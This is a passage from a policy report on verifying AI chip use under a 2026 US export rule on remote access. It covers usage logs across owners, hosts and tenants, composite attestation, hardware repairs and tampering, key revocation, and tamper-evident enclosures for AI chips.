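In November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

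Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the number of H100s at the threshold is

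12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758

or about 95 servers with eight GPUs each. TPP has no time component. It measures how much hardware the customers can reach, not how long they use it. The count covers one data centre, or several if they share work and data as a unified whole. Access to 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres would exceed the threshold, but the same access in two unlinked ones would not.

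Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. US export regulations define knowledge of a fact to include awareness that it is highly likely, so a provider cannot protect itself by declining to ask. A usage log would not meet the due diligence requirement unless it identified the customer.

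The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It also requires a licence if a data centre starts serving companies from listed countries after receiving its chips. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the licence, and Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing such access have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

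Foreign companies that help others evade the rule could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. The usual penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also apply, including civil fines of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

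The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Remote access is harder to check than physical shipments, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot see who is using them.

### A lawful chip with a forbidden user

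Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a company in Singapore, which passes the access on to its parent in Shanghai. Each GPU signs the verifier's nonce with the right device key, its firmware matches the reference values, and its reply arrives quickly enough to show that it is far from China. These results are correct, but they would be the same if the user were a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. A ping measures the distance between the chip and a landmark server, and the person sending work to the chip may be anywhere.

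To find the user, the verifier needs contracts and records of payments and company ownership. It may also need to look beyond the data centre's direct customer, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access". If the Singapore company were a reseller with 40 customers, the data centre would have to learn something about them too.

### Who can produce or withhold a usage log

Several companies may share control of one rented chip. In guidance for the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally rescinds, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the hardware, manage its digital security and use its computing power. Three roles matter for a usage log. The owner holds title to the chip, the host runs the server, and the tenant runs workloads on it. A neocloud is often both owner and host, but it may instead lease its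 chips from a finance company that never logs in to them.

| What the tenant rents | What the host can record without the tenant's help | Who can withhold a detailed usage log |
|---|---|---|
| A whole machine | Rental dates, power and network traffic | Mainly the tenant, which controls the software |
| An ordinary virtual machine | The same, and much of what the virtual machine does | The host or the tenant, depending on where the logging software runs |
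| A virtual machine in a trusted execution environment | Rental dates, GPUs assigned, power and network traffic | The tenant, which has paid to keep its work secret |

A tenant that rents a whole machine usually installs its own operating system and can remove any monitoring agent, including the one for Fleet Intelligence. It also gains host-level privileges, which, according to Monfared and colleagues, let it reset or forge an H100's usage counters. The host can require the agent in its contract and end the rental if the reports stop. The host also controls the network, so it could block the tenant's reports.

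With an ordinary virtual machine, the host runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among customers, and can use it to pause the virtual machine or read its memory. If several customers share a GPU, the host's software divides it and can record each customer's share. But if the host gives one virtual machine direct control of a GPU, the driver that reads the GPU's utilisation runs inside that virtual machine, where the tenant can switch off the logging. A verifier therefore has to know how the host assigned the GPU before blaming anyone for a missing log.

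Confidential computing is the industry's name for the use of trusted execution environments. A hospital might use it to analyse scans on a cloud company's GPUs without letting the company see the scans. Customers pay for this secrecy from the host, so a log that omits the model and the data does not indicate a refusal to disclose them.

The host may withhold some information to protect the tenant's privacy, but this does not excuse it from reporting when the virtual machine ran and how many GPUs it had. The host knows both facts because it needs them to bill the tenant.

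### Joining the evidence from two chips

Confidential computing on a GPU server depends on two kinds of chip, often from different makers. An Intel processor may isolate the virtual machine while an Nvidia GPU does most of the AI work. A tenant that checks only the processor could send its data to an unprotected GPU.

The security company CENSUS tested such a combination on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It used early-access machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and Nvidia H100s to find out whether a tenant could obtain consistent attestation from both chips.

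On the processor side, the virtual machine cannot itself sign evidence for an outside verifier. It writes a local report and passes it to a "quoting enclave", a protected program that runs on the same server but outside the virtual machine. The enclave signs the evidence with a key backed by Intel's certificates. Even a tenant that wants to report therefore depends on a program running on the host's server. The host should not be able to forge the signature, but it could presumably stop the enclave from running.

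The researchers also checked whether a tenant could work out the correct measurements in advance. They built their own operating system image, ran it on Google Cloud and compared the reported values with those they expected. One of the registers that record the start-up process matched exactly. They could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with a Google tool, although part of the firmware's source remained closed. They did not calculate the value of another register in advance because events during start-up made it hard to predict.

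CENSUS tested Intel's and Nvidia's attestation services with open-source tools and found that the core procedures worked as expected but did not together provide a complete proof. After every restart, the virtual machine had to put the GPU into a "ready" state before the GPU could do any work, but the attestation report did not show this state. The tenant also had to trust firmware it could not independently inspect. Because Intel can re-sign attestation keys, CENSUS advised customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying only on the service's result. It concluded that the surrounding tools needed to improve before they could support consistent, verifiable trust at scale.

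In confidential mode, CENSUS could not use the H100 feature that splits one GPU into several smaller ones. This limitation would make records simpler, because each confidential tenant had whole GPUs to itself and a record could link each device key to one tenant at a time.

Intel (2026) now documents a procedure called composite attestation, which returns both results together.

1. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and, through the Nvidia driver, from the GPUs.
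2. It sends all the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verifier.
3. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. Nvidia compares the GPU evidence with its reference values and returns a signed result.
5. Intel checks the certificate behind Nvidia's signature and puts the result into its own signed token, next to the processor's result.

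A single request can cover eight GPUs, and the token gives one overall pass or fail, followed by details for each GPU. Intel supports the procedure for H100s and B200s, on customers' own premises and at some cloud companies. The H100 can therefore be attested, even though Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for it.

The relying party receives one token, but both Intel's and Nvidia's verifiers must be working to produce it. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even if the processor's evidence is valid. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that customers' software try again. Intel Trust Authority can instead check the GPU evidence with a local verifier, which removes one call to Nvidia but still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate checks. If the relying party records only "no token received", it could wrongly blame the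 tenant for an outage at Nvidia.

Intel's sample token identifies each GPU and lists its model, driver version, firmware checks and certificate status. It does not include the GPU's active hours or the customer's name. A regulator could learn from the token that a tenant's work ran on protected hardware, but would need another record to learn whose work it was and how long it ran.

### One server and three customers

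Suppose a leasing company owns a server with eight H100s, a cloud company in Malaysia hosts it, and three customers rent it in November. No GPU on sale has a trustworthy meter yet, but assume each of these does, so the only uncertainty is who failed to report.

| Dates | Customer | What it rents | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 November | A, an animation studio | An ordinary virtual machine | 190 active hours, with details of the work |
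| 11–20 November | B, a software company | The whole machine | Missing |
| 21–30 November | C, a hospital | A confidential virtual machine | 205 active hours, with no details |

A chip registry would show eight GPUs with no log for 240 of the month's 720 hours. If the verifier marked the GPUs as non-reporting, the leasing company would find them harder to sell, and the cloud company might have to stop renting them out. The hospital could lose its server in the middle of a project. B would be unaffected, because it returned the server on 20 November and can rent another one.

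B is the most likely cause of the gap, since it controlled the software on the machine. But the host controlled the network, and a faulty switch could have blocked B's reports. A fair entry would note that no log arrived for B's rental and that B ran the reporting software, without accusing B of refusing to report. C's log needs no mark, although it contains much less than A's.

Marking chips can also hide a large violation. Eight H100s have only about 1 per cent of the computing power at the rule's threshold, so the gap on this server would matter little even if B's parent were in China. Now suppose B rented 100 such servers in the same data centre for the same ten days and sent no logs for any of them. Together, the 800 GPUs have a TPP of about 12.7 million, which is above the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform

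800 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 864,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations

in ten days, almost half of what it took to train Chinchilla. A registry organised by chip would show a ten-day gap on each of 100 servers, which might look like a network fault. Sorting the same gaps by tenant would show that they all belonged to one company.

A record for each tenant would need at least:

- the tenant's legal name, its ultimate parent and the location of both headquarters
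- the device keys of the GPUs it could use, and the times its access began and ended
- a signed meter reading from each GPU at the start and end of the rental
- who ran the reporting software
- the name of anyone to whom the tenant passed on its access.

The host could read a GPU's meter between rentals, when no tenant controls the machine. Suppose tenant B rents the GPU for 240 hours, after tenant A and before tenant C. If the meter stood at 4,190 hours when A left and 4,425 when C arrived, the GPU was active for 235 of B's 240 hours. The host would know this total even if B withheld its log. B could have tampered with the counters on today's GPUs, however, so the host would do better to rely on its own power meter.

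Confidential virtual machines can tie the record to the evidence. The processor's report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data, usually a nonce or a hash. A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the tenant's record would fit exactly. The signed evidence would then show that this virtual machine had presented this record, and nobody could later swap in another customer's name without changing the hash. It would not show that the name was true, because a front company's details also produce a valid hash.

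### Reporting totals without content

Tenants have good reasons to object to detailed logs. Their work may involve patients' records, trade secrets or unreleased models, and the host may be a competitor. A log store that covers every tenant would also be an attractive target for thieves. Even fingerprints of models reveal something, because anyone who sees the same hash in two customers' logs knows that both are using the same model.

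A chip could report totals, such as its active hours and the number of operations it performed, without revealing what it computed. The main test in the remote access rule requires even less information. Whether a data centre is above the threshold depends on who its customers are and how many chips they can use, and the host already needs most of that information for billing. A regulator enforcing this part of the rule has little reason to ask what a tenant computed.

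Totals can still reveal business secrets if the chip reports them often enough. A competitor might infer from a sudden rise in daily hours that a company has begun training a new model. Rahman and Tajdari could distinguish training from other work using readings taken once a second, without seeing the data. One total for each rental would be much safer for the tenant and would still show how much computing a missing log covered.

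The exemption for recommender systems is harder to check this way, because it depends on what the work is for. A shopping site's recommender and a language model could use the same number of GPUs for the same number of hours. The host cannot see which one is running in a confidential virtual machine.

A tenant that wants the exemption could disclose more, for example by letting an independent verifier compare its virtual machine's measurements with reference values for a known recommender program. CENSUS's tests suggest that this would only partly work, because the researchers could not predict every measurement. The launch measurements also describe the software that the virtual machine started with, not everything it ran later. The verifier might also need to see contracts or inspect the service itself. A tenant from a listed country could still keep its work secret, but the host would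 then have to count that tenant's GPUs towards the threshold.

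## Modified hardware: what attestation detects and what it misses

Most changes owners make to a machine are harmless, such as replacing a failed part or installing better cooling, but some could weaken monitoring. A remote verifier has to tell the two apart using the evidence the machine sends.

The most detailed public example is a prototype for checking that the parts inside a laptop or server are the ones its maker installed. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), finalised in December 2022 as NIST Special Publication 1800-34, describes the prototype. Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate supplied hardware. Like the IR 8320 series, the guide is voluntary and is meant for organisations that check their own machines.

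Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) write that a device has integrity if it is genuine and all changes to it were "authorized and expected". A repaired machine can meet this definition, but the verifier needs a record that someone authorised the repair.

### Checking a machine against its parts list

The check has six steps, which vary slightly between makers.

1. At the factory, the maker lists the machine's components, with details such as model and serial number, in a platform certificate and signs it. The certificate also identifies the machine's security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module, which ties the list to one machine.
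2. The buyer copies the certificate from the machine or downloads it from the maker's website.
3. The buyer's software checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates to the maker's root certificate.
4. The machine proves that it is the one named in the certificate. A Dell server does this by answering a challenge with a private key created at the factory.
5. The software scans the machine and compares the parts it finds with the list. Dell's tool reports a mismatch if a listed part is missing or different, and logs what it expected and what it found.
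6. The buyer adds the machine to its inventory and repeats the comparison while the machine is in use.

If the third or fourth step fails, Dell's tool stops before comparing any parts, because the list may be forged or belong to another machine. Dell's and HPE's tools work without an internet connection, so a data centre on an isolated network could use the same approach.

To test the comparison, Diamond and colleagues at NIST gave Intel's software the parts list of a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate. The software rejected both. The team also changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring software detected the change. These tests show that the software detects ordinary discrepancies, but not how well it would withstand deliberate deception. The team acknowledges that it did not carry out a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers.

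### When a repair changes the list

A verifier of AI servers should expect frequent repairs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

Suppose a server's platform certificate lists eight GPUs, and a technician replaces the fifth after it fails.

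| Stage | Fifth GPU on the signed list | Fifth GPU in the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A105 | A105 | Match |
| After the repair | A105 | B362 | Mismatch |
| After the record is updated | B362, replacing A105 | B362 | Match |

The mismatch is correct, since the server is no longer as the maker built it, and it will recur at every check until someone updates the record. The NIST project demonstrated three ways to do this:

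- The owner issues a delta certificate, a signed record of one change that refers back to the original certificate. Later changes extend the chain.
- The owner uploads the new configuration to Intel, which generates new signed records.
- Dell's technicians create a new parts list on site, and Dell signs it with the same authority that signed the original.

A delta certificate works well for a company that checks its own servers. A regulator could not rely on one signed by the owner alone, because the owner could approve any change. Intel's signature is only somewhat better, since Intel depends on the configuration the owner uploads. Dell's method gives a regulator the most assurance, because Dell's own technician has been at the machine.

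The update also has to arrive promptly. If a server is repaired on Monday and its new certificate arrives on Thursday, the server will fail every check in between. An owner that reported the repair in advance could have the server marked "under repair, certificate due Thursday" instead of "altered".

The record should also cover the removed GPU, A105, which still has its device key and may work again after a repair. A chip registry should therefore show that B362 joined the server and whether A105 went back to the maker, into storage or to a scrapyard. Without the entry for A105, an owner could report working GPUs as broken and sell them while its servers still matched their certificates.

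### Which modifications leave a trace

Whether a verifier notices a modification depends on what the machine measures and which parts can identify themselves.

| Modification | What appears in the evidence | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different firmware | Changed measurements | The owner's update records |
| A listed part with its own key is swapped | A signature from an unexpected key | Inspection |
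| A listed part without a key is swapped | A different serial number, if the new part reports its own | Inspection |
| An unlisted part is swapped | Nothing | Inspection |
| The board, cooling or wiring is changed | Often nothing | Inspection, a cover sensor, or temperature and power readings |
| Someone copies the device key | Valid signatures | Conflicting logs or replies from two places |

Changed firmware is the easiest modification to detect, although Diamond and colleagues note that a changed measurement on one of their Seagate drives could mean either a routine update or an attack. The verifier needs reference values to tell the two apart, but few makers of firmware and operating systems publish them, according to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a blog post by a security practitioner.

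A key is stronger evidence than a serial number that a part has not been swapped. The Seagate drives hold their own certificates and can sign a reply to a challenge. Many other parts only report a serial number, which a counterfeit could also report. A modern data-centre GPU has a device key, so a verifier that knows which keys to expect should detect a replaced GPU, but it might not detect a new power supply.

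Some changes don't involve any listed part. Intel's tool scans the motherboard, processor, memory, drives, power supplies and some other parts, but not the heat sinks or network cables. If an operator recables two clusters to work as one, every GPU will still have the right key and the approved firmware, but the combined cluster can train a much larger model. The monitoring system that Cankaya proposes for rival states therefore requires physical security. Guards and inspectors would check that its devices were wired and installed correctly, without having to examine the silicon.

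A sensor can help detect changes inside the case. One of HP's laptops in the NIST project disables itself when someone removes the cover, and an administrator has to unlock it. The sensor records that someone opened the laptop but not what they did, so a technician replacing a battery would set it off too.

The theft of a device key is more serious than any other change, because the verifier relies on the key for everything else. Once someone has a copy, a valid signature no longer proves that a statement came from the chip. The verifier can still trust evidence it received before the theft, but not evidence that arrives later with an earlier date, since the thief can sign a statement with any date. If both the chip and the thief keep sending logs, the verifier may receive two different entries with the same number, each with a valid signature. It would then know that at least one was false,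 but not which one.

### Excluded threats and revoked keys

Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have undermined their attestation. Chip makers generally do not promise to prevent this. Nvidia's white paper on the H100's confidential computing features has a section on out-of-scope threats, and Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that the company did not claim these features could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari finds that confidential computing generally excludes such tampering from the threats it covers.

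The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious administrator or a hacked server. It matters more to a regulator, because the company under scrutiny owns the machine and can work on it in private for years. If a law required only "attestation", a product could comply even though its maker had excluded the regulator's main concern.

The protection needed depends on who might tamper with the chips. Ansari expects commercial companies to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing protections can in principle address. Well-funded groups could physically attack selected chips. A state could do so with specialised laboratories but would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so Ansari worries more about a state compromising a whole production run. The paper proposes that tampering should cost companies and groups more than compliance,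 and that tampering by a state should leave evidence.

When a maker learns that someone has copied a key, it can revoke the matching certificate. It typically adds the certificate to a signed list of revoked certificates or, as Nvidia does, reports its status through an online service. A verifier can also withdraw trust on its own. In one system in the NIST prototype, administrators can remove a single certificate or a whole chain. The chip can still compute after a revocation, but its evidence no longer passes verification.

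A maker can revoke the certificate of a single chip, or it can revoke one higher in the chain, which affects every chip whose certificate depends on it and may cover a whole product line. Suppose a maker has sold 400,000 chips of one model, and investigators find copies of 40 keys. If thieves broke into the 40 chips individually, the maker can revoke those 40 certificates. If a design flaw exposes every key in the model, nobody knows how many other keys have been stolen, and the maker may have to revoke the whole line. The other 399,960 chips would then fail attestation too, although nearly all of their owners might be honest.

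Those owners may have no way to fix the problem. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* points out that no software update can change a key fused into the hardware, so such a flaw can permanently affect an entire generation of chips. But slow revocation is also risky. According to the same post, some vulnerable processors still had trusted attestation status months after researchers disclosed the problem in 2022.

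A registry could limit the harm to honest owners by recording "certificate revoked for this model on 3 May" instead of "failed attestation". The regulator could then accept other evidence for these chips, such as inspections and readings from an external power meter. If the chips needed renewable licences to run, the regulator would have to arrange this before revoking the certificate, because otherwise all 400,000 might stop working when their current licences ran out.

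An inspector can confirm that a chip is present and has the right serial number, but may find no sign that someone copied its key a year earlier. The inspector could rule that out only if the chip had a casing that nobody could open without leaving a mark.

### A rule-checking processor in a protective enclosure

Petrie and Aarne combine such a casing with a small computer that monitors the chip. They call the design flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It has two parts:

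- The guarantee processor observes what the AI chip does, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The model and data stay on site, and the certificate need not reveal them.
- The secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the AI chip, and protects both from physical tampering.

Anyone could examine the processor's design, and the parties could require several signatures before it accepted new rules. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the processor sits on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip, probably in the network card. This would make it hard for the owner to hide what a group of chips was doing together.

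A flexHEG processor could check a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. This is harder than reading a meter on each chip, because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The flexHEG processors would instead keep a separate count for each chip that had contributed, and replace it only when a higher count arrived. A would then have 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

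This would provide the trustworthy usage log that current GPUs lack, as long as nobody could interfere with the processor or its measurements.

#### When evidence of tampering is enough

The protection the enclosure must provide depends on the parties' goal. Petrie and Aarne argue that for verifying an agreement, it only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves a trace. They assume that a party would cheat only in secret, since it could break the agreement openly without touching the enclosures. A party might alter a few chips undetected, but a large training run would require altering thousands, and random inspections would probably find some of those.

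Enforcement requires more than proof of tampering, because it aims to limit what an owner can do in future, even one who no longer cares about being caught. A broken seal would prove that the owner had removed the guarantee processor, but the owner could still use the chip for forbidden work. The enclosure must therefore detect the intrusion and permanently disable the chip before anyone can bypass the rules.

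The argument is sound for chips in known buildings but weaker for smuggled chips, because a broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it. A regulator worried mainly about diversion would need the stronger enclosure or a licence that expires.

The stronger enclosure, which disables its chip, also makes false alarms more expensive. If 0.1 per cent of 100,000 enclosures gave a false alarm each year, tamper-evident ones would cause 100 unnecessary inspections, while the stronger ones would destroy 100 working chips, worth $2 million at $20,000 each.

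Some enclosures would erase the chip's secret keys when tampered with, and others would derive a key from the physical properties of the casing, so that damaging the casing destroyed the key. Either way, the chip could no longer sign valid evidence, and the verifier's only sign of this would be that the chip's reports had stopped. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any chip that misses one. A network failure could also cause a missed signal, so an inspector would examine the enclosure. Finding it intact would suggest an outage, while damage would suggest tampering or a careless technician.

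#### Heat and maintenance

Enclosures like this already protect small security processors that handle cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, though Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also difficult because opening the enclosure defeats its purpose. If each GPU had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72, the size of one of Nvidia's current systems, would have a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure that year. The maker could include spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place, but the buyer would have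 to pay for the spares.

### What exists and what still needs research

Ansari rated the readiness of these mechanisms in April 2026. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
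| Remote attestation that builds on commercial products | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Verified claims about AI work using flexHEG | Requires R&D |

Developers have built a prototype of the part of flexHEG that takes detailed power measurements. It does not include the enclosure or the connection to the chip's data path. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions.

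Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They thought a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, with deployment in two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing hardware. Building it into new chips would take longer. They estimated that these chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work.

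A basic tamper-evident enclosure could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take two to ten person-years. These methods include seals and round-the-clock cameras. Inspectors already use both to monitor nuclear material, and most data centres have the cameras. Some older seals can be defeated, but defeating them unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder. The scheme would still need rules for repairs, so that nobody could pass off tampering as maintenance. A technician who broke a seal to replace a GPU might have to do so on camera, fit a new numbered seal, and send the verifier the new seal's number with the updated parts list.
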